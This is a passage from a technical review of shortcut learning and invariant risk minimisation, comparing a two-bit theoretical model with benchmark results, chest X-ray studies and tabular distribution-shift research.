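| ERM | 81.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.4% |
| V-REx | 78.3% | 66.6% | 73.9% | 69.9% |

With noise, V-REx was ahead of ERM in both cases, but it fell behind ERM on both noisy datasets when Qiao and Low treated each of the four groups as a separate environment. IRM was behind ERM on all four noisy versions. On PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM, and the best method was Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels.

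Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Their networks had already been trained on many other photographs, so they needed less further training and had less opportunity to memorise. The shortcut, gender, may also be harder to see than hair colour, whereas in Colored MNIST the shortcut, colour, is much easier to see than the shape of a digit. And the two environments differed by less than 2 percentage points in how often the shortcut was right, compared with 10 in Colored MNIST. Under the theory's scaling, detecting the smaller gap would take more than 25 times as much data.

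### Can these benchmarks detect shortcuts?

Whether all this counts against IRM depends on whether the benchmarks penalise reliance on a shortcut at all. The two-bit model gives a simple condition. Take a predictor that follows both inputs when they agree, and follows X2 in a share s of the cases where they conflict. Then

accuracy at (α, β) = 1 − α + s·(α − β)

Relying more on the shortcut therefore raises accuracy wherever β is below α and lowers it wherever β is above α. Suppose α is 0.25 and β averages 0.15 in training. If β is 0.2 at test time, the models that rely most on the shortcut do best in both training and testing, so the test gives the highest scores to the models it is supposed to expose. If β is 0.9 at test time, those models still do best in training but do worst on the test. This happens in Colored MNIST, and Ye and colleagues gave it as a reason not to choose models by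 their training accuracy under correlation shift.

Models also differ in how accurately they read the stable feature, which moves training and test accuracy in the same direction. Suppose two networks each follow the colour in half of the conflicts. One reads every digit correctly and scores 80% in training and 42.5% in testing at β = 0.9. The other misreads a tenth of the digits and scores 77.5% and 40%. The first network scores higher in both settings, although both networks rely heavily on the shortcut. A positive correlation between training and test accuracy across many models is therefore weak evidence that the models are free of shortcuts.

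In DomainBed, choosing ERM's settings by accuracy on the training environments instead of the test environment lowered its test accuracy by only 1.5 points on average over the five datasets of ordinary pictures. For IRM on Colored MNIST, the drop was 18.4 points. Training accuracy is thus a fairly good guide for choosing settings on the ordinary pictures. The scores alone don't show whether this is because shortcuts do little harm there or because the shortcuts in the training pictures still work in the test pictures.

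Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had doubts about the datasets. They noted that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled cartoons, and they proposed medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities as better tests. Ye and colleagues defended the special methods in part, arguing that ERM did well in DomainBed because the datasets had the wrong kind of shift, though their own results on CelebA and NICO weaken this defence.

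Qiao and Low's explanation is harder to dismiss. If two environments are almost identical, or if the shortcut offers ERM little advantage, a draw between IRM and ERM isn't evidence of how IRM would perform under better conditions. Practitioners can still use the result to predict performance on similar data, which is more useful if most real datasets resemble CelebA more than Colored MNIST. Benchmark scores can't show how typical such datasets are.

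### Waterbirds, Spawrious and the testbeds of 2026

The general view of ERM has changed little since. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) still starts from the observation that no method consistently beats it. Researchers also still use synthetic tests, though many have moved to semi-synthetic ones, which combine realistic pictures with a correlation that the researcher chooses. Waterbirds and Spawrious are two examples. Spawrious is a set of artificial images of dogs in which each breed appears against particular backgrounds in training and different ones at test time.

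Medina and colleagues ran IRM on three of these datasets, which makes their results a direct test of whether success carries over. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 25.1% | 64.6% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds | 23.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| Spawrious, easy version | 84.1% | 86.2% | – |
| Spawrious, hard version | 54.9% | 35.2% | – |

The easy version of Spawrious replaces one background with another (such as dirt with beach), while the hard version replaces several backgrounds with several others. IRM makes large gains on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds but loses almost 20 points on the hard version. The test backgrounds are new for the dog breeds shown on them, so the shift differs from the pure reversal in Colored MNIST.

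The gain on Waterbirds also needs a closer look, because other groups report very different numbers for the same dataset. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, is another recent source of scores:

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | ERM | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medina and colleagues | 23.7% | 86.0% | +62.3 |
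| Yadav and colleagues | 70.8% | 91.6% | +20.8 |
| Qiao and Low, two environments | 81.5% | 82.6% | +1.1 |
| Qiao and Low, four groups as environments | 86.7% | 84.9% | −1.8 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each team fed the data to ERM. Qiao and Low gave every environment equal weight. When the environments are the four groups, the background agrees with the bird in exactly half of the weighted training data (β = 0.5 in two-bit terms), so it doesn't help ERM predict the bird. Medina and colleagues drew examples for ERM at random from a modified version of the dataset, but drew equally from each environment for IRM. Some of IRM's 60-point lead may therefore come from the sampling rather than the penalty.

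A method's gain also varies between datasets within a single study. In the comparison by Yadav and colleagues, group DRO improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy by 20.8 points on Waterbirds, but by only 5.8 on MetaShift and 1.2 on NICO++, two other photo datasets. LISA, which blends training examples, gained 18.4 points on Waterbirds but lost 1.5 on MetaShift. Waterbirds also no longer distinguishes the leading methods well, because three of them score between 92.3% and 92.5%, which is within the variation between runs.

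The methods in both 2026 papers require someone to name the shortcut. Yadav and colleagues cut out the animal or object in each picture, use an image generator to add new backgrounds, and train the network to represent all the versions alike. Medina and colleagues train one network to recognise the label and another to recognise the background, and penalise the first for using the same parts of the picture as the second. Their method raised worst-group accuracy on the hard version of Spawrious to 66.3%, from 55.4% for the best existing method they tested. On Waterbirds, five variants of the method scored between 85.1% and 87.5%, so whether it beats group DRO depends on the variant. Naming the shortcut helps because pooled data don't identify the stable feature, but it can't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

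Spurious-Motif, a graph benchmark, is the closest to the original two-bit environment. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this benchmark, in which each graph joins one of three small patterns to one of three larger base structures. The pattern alone determines the label, so α is 0. In training, the base matches the pattern with probability 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the version. At test time the match is random, so a model that uses only the base scores 33%.

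With unlimited data, ERM should ignore the base and score 100%. The networks scored far lower. An established method that rates the importance of each connection reached 52.7%, 49.1% and 44.2% as the shortcut grew stronger. The low score even with the weakest shortcut suggests that the patterns are hard for these networks to learn, a difficulty the two-bit model leaves out.

Cai and colleagues then repeatedly fed the importance scores back into the network and fine-tuned it to work with this feedback. With the strongest shortcut, the scores identified the stable feature better than before, and the chance that a connection in the true pattern outranked one outside it rose from 72% to 80%. Accuracy did not improve; it was 44.2% before and 42.5% after.

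## Studies of real shifts

Researchers can check the model's assumptions to find out whether the two-bit results apply to data that nobody built around a shortcut. X1 has to keep its relation to the label while only β changes. The labels have to be equally frequent and equally noisy in every environment. The learner has to receive the two features separately and have environments that differ in β. Chest X-rays provide the clearest examples of a shortcut, but even they break some of these assumptions. Census and health records often break the first assumption.

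### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient network at Indiana University. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on the first two sources, separately and together, and kept the Indiana images for testing. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%), so recognising the hospital helps a great deal in predicting the label. The hospital is also easy to recognise, as a network trained to identify it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images.

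The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone. Its high combined score therefore comes mostly from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's. A rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

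Zech and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. Some of it is unavoidable, because recognising the hospital can't help to rank patients who all come from the same place. The network trained on both sources did best of the three in Indiana. However, only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The combined score therefore greatly overstated how well the network detects pneumonia, but this comparison doesn't show that the shortcut made detection worse.

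A second experiment comes close to a two-bit design with real images. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but they varied how the cases were split between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
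| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The third column gives the score of a rule that uses only the hospital. In the first row, 99% of the pneumonia patients and 47% of the others come from Mount Sinai, so the rule scores (0.99 + 0.53)/2, or 0.76.

As the hospital became more informative, the score on familiar hospitals rose and the score in Indiana fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the confidence intervals for the Indiana scores of 0.641 (0.552–0.730) and 0.732 (0.645–0.819) overlap. The significance tests also compare each network's score on familiar hospitals with its score in Indiana, rather than comparing the Indiana scores with one another.

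The hospital corresponds to X2 here, but the usual two-bit test reverses the cue's correlation with the label, while this one introduces a new value of the cue, Indiana. If that value were identical in every Indiana image and contributed a fixed amount to the log-odds, as X2 does in the two-bit model, it would raise or lower all the predictions together and leave their ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. A real fall in AUC would need another cause. The network may have learned less about lungs, or the traces it uses to identify a hospital may vary from one Indiana image to the next.

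IRM with the two hospitals as environments would not remove this shortcut. Like the hospital logo in the earlier example, each hospital's traces occur in only one environment, so the invariance check can't detect them. Equalising the hospitals' pneumonia rates works better because it removes the association between hospital and pneumonia.

### One source for each label

Early COVID-19 classifiers had an even stronger shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced the way several teams had built their training data. All 408 positive images came from a collection of figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and all 112,120 negative images came from NIH. The source therefore predicted the label perfectly, which corresponds to β = 0.

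At β = 0, the training loss doesn't favor using the lungs over using the source, and knowing the environments doesn't help. If each source is an environment, a representation that encodes only the source is invariant and has zero training loss, so it would satisfy IRM.

The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a seemingly better dataset, in which the positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. These networks also did well on images from familiar sources and poorly on the others.

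DeGrave and colleagues then checked whether a change in the stable relation could explain the gap. Images from published papers may show unusually clear signs of disease. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient with normal-looking lungs can test positive. In two-bit terms, α would then be higher in Spain. They relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, which makes a changed α a less likely explanation.

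The most direct evidence comes from editing the images. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that show the patient's left or right side between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker typical of the negative ones lowered them. Both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds. These edits correspond to flipping X2 in the toy environment while leaving X1 unchanged.

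An external test can miss a shortcut that also works in the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both. Using such cues can therefore raise a network's score on the external test too, just as a network that follows X2 does well whenever β stays low. From several pieces of evidence, DeGrave and colleagues inferred that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, but they did not measure the share directly.

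### Shortcuts spread across the image

In the two-bit model, deleting X2 removes the spurious cue and leaves X1 unchanged. The hospital cue is harder to remove from the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, because it is spread across the image. They divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each and found that, on average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. The side markers were especially informative, but removing them would leave many other traces of the hospital, perhaps from the scanner or image compression.

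The same problem arose within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, where a network could tell emergency department images from inpatient ones without a single error on 6,254 test images. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A network trained at only one hospital may therefore still be able to use location as a shortcut.

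*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) tried to remove such cues from COVID-19 data by avoiding large age differences between the groups and low-resolution images taken from PDFs, and by cropping the images to the lungs. Networks still learned to use features specific to the source. One possible explanation in the paper is that a hospital reserved a particular machine for its COVID-19 ward, in which case the machine's signature would also appear in the lung area of the images.

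Another approach is to test a dataset for particular cues before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, that property is a potential shortcut. The study found that both sharpness and contrast were potential shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found neither cue in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test can find only the cues that somebody thought to check. One of the three curated datasets came from BIMCV, an archive that also supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. The negative images in that dataset came from another archive, and combining the two still produced a shortcut.

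For these images, X2 is better thought of as a large set of cues than as one bit. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for linear models, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions, so two or three hospitals are unlikely to be enough.

### Changing relations in tabular data

A row of census data often leaves out important causes of the label, while a chest X-ray contains much of what a doctor needs to see. The relation between the recorded census features and the label can therefore change from place to place.

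In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of places or periods, such as California and Puerto Rico, using five datasets of US Census and traffic records. A model trained on the first of a pair can lose accuracy on the second for two reasons. Some kinds of input may become more common (an X-shift), or the same input may go with different labels (a Y|X-shift). To separate the two, Liu and colleagues reweighted both datasets towards inputs that are common in both and compared the model's error rates. They counted any increase in error on these shared inputs as a Y|X-shift.

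Out of 169 pairs with an accuracy drop of more than 8 points, 87.2% had a drop that came mostly from Y|X-shifts. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) The next table shows some of the individual shifts. The last column measures how well a method's accuracy on the source predicts its accuracy on the target, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation:

| Task | Shift | Accuracy drop | Share from Y\|X | R² |
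|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
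| Income | Younger to older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by sampling different age groups, while the others occur naturally. Source accuracy predicts target accuracy fairly well in the last two rows, where Y|X-shifts matter little, and poorly in the others. All 169 pairs have a large drop, so the 87.2% applies to harmful shifts, not all shifts between places.

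These results fit the two-bit model, in which a change in β also produces mainly a Y|X-shift, but they don't show whether any stable feature remains. A large Y|X share shows only that something about the relation between X and Y is unstable. Suppose ERM's decisions follow X2 and the environment changes from (0.25, 0.15) to (0.25, 0.9). The error rate rises from 15% to 90%, and Liu and colleagues' method attributes 87% of that rise to Y|X. If the features are swapped, so that the model follows X1 and the environment changes from (0.15, 0.25) to (0.9, 0.25), the method attributes the same share to Y|X, even though the supposedly stable feature is the one that changed.

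Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause most Y|X-shifts in tabular data. Two people with the same education and occupation may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because of economic conditions that the census doesn't record. They expect such shifts to be rarer for images and text, where people usually assign labels by looking at the input. If that's right, assuming a fixed α is more realistic for photographs than for census data. However, a photograph with a clear subject also has an α close to 0, so with unlimited data, using the shortcut wouldn't make ERM more accurate.

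The paper's practical advice is mostly about data. A small validation set from the new location helped considerably with choosing models. Liu and colleagues also show how to find the groups for whom the relation changed most. Between California and Puerto Rico, it changed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2024), a revised version of the same study, reports that robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model class and settings mattered more than the details of the robust objective.

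### Using only causal features

If X1 is a cause of the label and X2 is not, somebody who knows the subject could select X1 by hand instead of using IRM. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this approach in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted each task's features by causal role, using published research and their own knowledge. For predicting diabetes, for example, they classified education and former smoking as causal. They classified obesity as "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

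In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in new domains, within the margin of error. The wider set of arguably causal features did better than the strictly causal set. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones helped in all five tasks that had any, even though a model that used only the anti-causal features did no better than a constant prediction in the domains it was trained on.

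The two-bit model can explain part of this. If β changes only slightly, a predictor that relies on X2 still outperforms one that uses only X1. Similarly, in Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, the causal features performed best only when the shift was strong.

But the model also predicts that the accuracy of X1 alone stays the same in every environment, and this prediction failed. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy in new domains as the models with all features, and significantly more in seven tasks. The only apparent exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the majority label.

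That exception points to a weakness in the measure. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the majority label. If 90% of labels are negative in training and 85% in the new domain, a model that always predicts "negative" loses 5 points of accuracy without using any feature. Some of the causal models' losses may therefore reflect a change in label frequency rather than an unstable relation. Two-bit environments can't produce this effect because both labels are always equally common.

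### Are the causal features really causal?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether the selected features were stable. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and full models, and found that many of the features classed as causal were among those whose relation to the label changed most. These included place of birth and race for predicting income, and age and some disabilities for predicting public health coverage. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed. They conclude that the causal features were either misclassified or confounded by something unrecorded, so Nastl and Hardt's study did not test the theory under its own assumptions.

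They illustrate this with a simulation:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r is a set of other features. In training s is 1, and at test time it is either 1 or −1. Using all features works better in the first case and using only x works better in the second.

The exact errors show how large the change has to be. Suppose the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and B is the sum of the squares of b. The mean squared errors are then

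only x: 1 + s²·B
all features: 1 + (1 − s)²·B

Using only x is better when s is below ½, meaning the relation between r and y has lost more than half of its strength. The equation generates y from r in the same way as from x, so the two differ only because s changes, just as the two bits in the two-bit model differ only because β changes.

Nastl and Hardt partly answer this objection. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Very few subsets clearly beat the full set, and all of those were in one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. In that task, removing the skill being tested (rounding, for example) improved accuracy in new domains. The skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this exception doesn't favour causal features either.

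These checks make it unlikely that one misplaced feature explains the results. They are less convincing about several mistakes at once, since the diabetes data alone have 25 features and more than 33 million possible subsets. They also can't address incomplete data, because no subset of the recorded features includes an unrecorded cause. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their selection may omit causes and that the relations may be confounded. They claim only that the assumptions of the causal theory are unrealistic for data of this kind. The objection supports that claim, because if a team with expert advice can't find features that are causal, complete and stable, a practitioner probably can't either.

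One reason using all features might work, according to Nastl and Hardt, is that the best classifier for one domain is the best for all if each domain is a positive reweighting of the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, but not in general. The domains (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.9), for example, are positive reweightings of each other, but their best classifiers use X2 in opposite ways. The explanation therefore fits X-shifts better than the Y|X-shifts that Liu and colleagues found so common.

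### Hidden causes that change everything together

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) builds a different explanation on the idea of unrecorded causes. If a hidden factor influences both the features and the label, and its distribution varies between environments, then the frequency of the features, the frequency of the label and the relation between them can all change together. The two-bit assumption that only one relation changes then fails, and there may be no stable feature.

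In one simulation, the outcome increases with X within every environment. But a hidden factor that differs between environments shifts X and the outcome in opposite directions, so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. ERM, IRM, V-REx and group DRO all learned this wrong direction. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as the mean and quantiles of X, recovered the right direction. Adding another variable that carries information about the hidden factor improved the predictions further.

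Reddy and colleagues prove that under such shifts a good predictor has to learn relations specific to each environment, which is the opposite of the advice behind IRM. They also prove that features with no causal role can help because they carry information about the hidden factor. The approach needs a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new environment, which it summarises.

Slides for the 2026 version of the work, *When Shifts Happen*, compare methods on Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. The first three columns give accuracy in new domains, and the last gives accuracy in familiar ones:

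| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features | All features, familiar domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 83.6% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% | 78.4% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.2% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% | 59.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features helps little, and for three of the five methods it slightly lowers accuracy. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using only a narrow set of causal features than for using every feature.

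IRM was about 12 points less accurate than the ordinary network even in familiar domains, and it was also much less accurate in new ones. This may be because every relation varies a little between environments, in which case a heavy penalty pushes IRM towards the zero predictor, as in the exact theory. Poor tuning would have a similar effect, and the scores don't show which is responsible. In Nastl and Hardt's experiments, none of the five causal training methods, which included IRM and V-REx, improved on standard models with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where the methods could be run.

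### Unequal label frequencies and noise

Differences in label frequency can matter a lot, as the pneumonia data show. Suppose a sign on the X-ray is present in 75% of patients with pneumonia and 25% of those without it, at every hospital. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images are labeled as pneumonia, a patient with the sign has a 61% probability of pneumonia. At NIH, where the rate is 1.2%, the probability is 3.5%. A doctor would call the sign equally reliable at both hospitals, but IRM would reject it because the average label given the sign differs.

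An equal-risk penalty has a similar problem. With labels of +1 and −1, a predictor that always outputs the local average label has a square loss of 0.45 at Mount Sinai and 0.02 at NIH. A method such as V-REx would penalise that difference even though neither prediction uses a shortcut. Balancing the labels within each hospital first would solve both problems in this example, but predictions for a new hospital would then have to be adjusted for that hospital's pneumonia rate.

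The label noise also varied. Zech and colleagues' software labeled a Mount Sinai image positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the NIH and Indiana labels were stricter. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore come from different definitions of "pneumonia". If so, the relation between the lungs and the label also changes, and α is no longer constant.

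### Environments recorded in the data

IRM needs a label for the environment each example came from, since pooled data isn't enough to identify the stable feature. Many real datasets record a hospital, a camera or a date that can serve as this label. *WILDS* (2020) assembled ten such datasets, including tissue images from different hospitals, satellite images from different times and places, and photographs from wildlife cameras. In each, models trained in the ordinary way did worse on new environments than on familiar ones.

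The iWildCam wildlife data resemble the cows and camels example. The background and the mix of animals both vary from camera to camera, and *WILDS* suggests that this encourages a network to associate particular species with particular places. The study trained networks with IRM, group DRO and CORAL, treating each camera as an environment. CORAL makes the features of different environments statistically similar. IRM did especially badly. HyperAI's public leaderboard, *Image Classification On Iwildcam2020 Wilds*, lists an accuracy of 71.6% for ERM, 72.7% for group DRO and 73.3% for CORAL. The gains over ERM are about the size of the variation between group DRO's runs. Fish, a method that aligns gradients across environments, scored 63.2%.

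IRM's failure on iWildCam may say little about invariance itself. All methods used the model settings chosen for ERM, and *WILDS* suspects a fault in how IRM's penalty was estimated. The usual estimator multiplies the slopes from two separate groups of examples, because for independent groups the average product equals the squared slope. But if both groups come from the same few images, a group with steep slopes leaves shallow ones for the other. For a camera with N images, the average product is

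(true slope)² − σ²/(N − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the slope from image to image. With 11 images and a true slope of zero, the estimated penalty is −σ²/10. The network can then lower its objective by making its slopes more variable, and a large λ makes this more attractive. The two-bit analysis has no such problem because it calculates the penalty from exact probabilities.

A second difficulty is that recorded environments may not differ in the relevant way. Cameras differ in background, lighting and mix of species all at once, whereas the theory requires differences that expose the shortcut without changing the stable relation. There can also be too few environments. Only eight of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks had at least two training domains with enough data to run the invariance methods. Many of these tasks come from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*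 (2023), a collection designed for studying distribution shift.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark* (2021) added unlabelled data, which are often much easier to collect than labelled examples. It tested methods that make features similar across environments, train a network on its own predictions, or learn from the inputs without labels (self-supervised learning). These methods also had limited success.

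### What pretraining changes

Many networks are now pretrained on a large general dataset before they are trained on the task. The main networks in both X-ray studies were pretrained to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large image database, and both still relied on the hospital or the source. DeGrave and colleagues had expected pretraining to discourage reliance on features specific to one dataset. They also tested a smaller network without pretraining and a simple classifier on top of fixed ImageNet features. The performance gap between familiar and new hospitals was no smaller for either. The three models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

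The two-bit rule suggests that pretraining should help when it lowers the effective α below β, because ERM's decisions then switch to the stable feature. Pretraining can lower the effective α by helping a network read the stable feature more accurately, but it can't change how often the shortcut agrees with the label. This matches Dranker and colleagues' experiment, in which BERT mostly ignored a planted marker that was less reliable than its predictions from the text. In the COVID-19 data, the source always matched the label, so no improvement in reading lungs could have made the source the less reliable cue.

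This evidence comes from image classifiers of 2018 to 2021 and one early language model. Current language models and reward models, which score another model's answers, learn from far broader data and often perform tasks they weren't separately trained on. The argument about α and β applies to them only if someone trains them further on data that contain a shortcut. It doesn't predict which correlations they pick up from general training, where the environments are hard to list.

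### Assumptions and evidence

| Two-bit assumption | Evidence from real data | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The stable relation stays fixed | Liu and colleagues trace most large accuracy drops in tabular data to changed relations. For COVID-19 images, a check by DeGrave and colleagues found no sign that such a change explains the gap. | The assumption is more plausible for images. In tabular data, IRM may have no useful predictor to find. |
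| Only one relation changes | Causal features lost as much accuracy as all features in the study by Nastl and Hardt. Reddy and colleagues show how a hidden cause can change several relations together. | Information about the new environment can be more useful than invariance. |
| Label frequency and noise are equal | Zech and colleagues found pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, partly because of different labelling. | IRM and equal-risk penalties can reject a medically reliable sign. |
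| The features are separate inputs | Most regions of an X-ray reveal the hospital, and networks still used source cues after *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* cropped images to the lungs. | Removing a known cue may leave others, and IRM may need many more environments. |
| Environments are known and differ in β | *WILDS* records cameras and hospitals, but these differ in many ways at once. In the COVID-19 data, the source and the label coincide. | Environment labels alone are not enough. Balanced or newly collected data may help more. |
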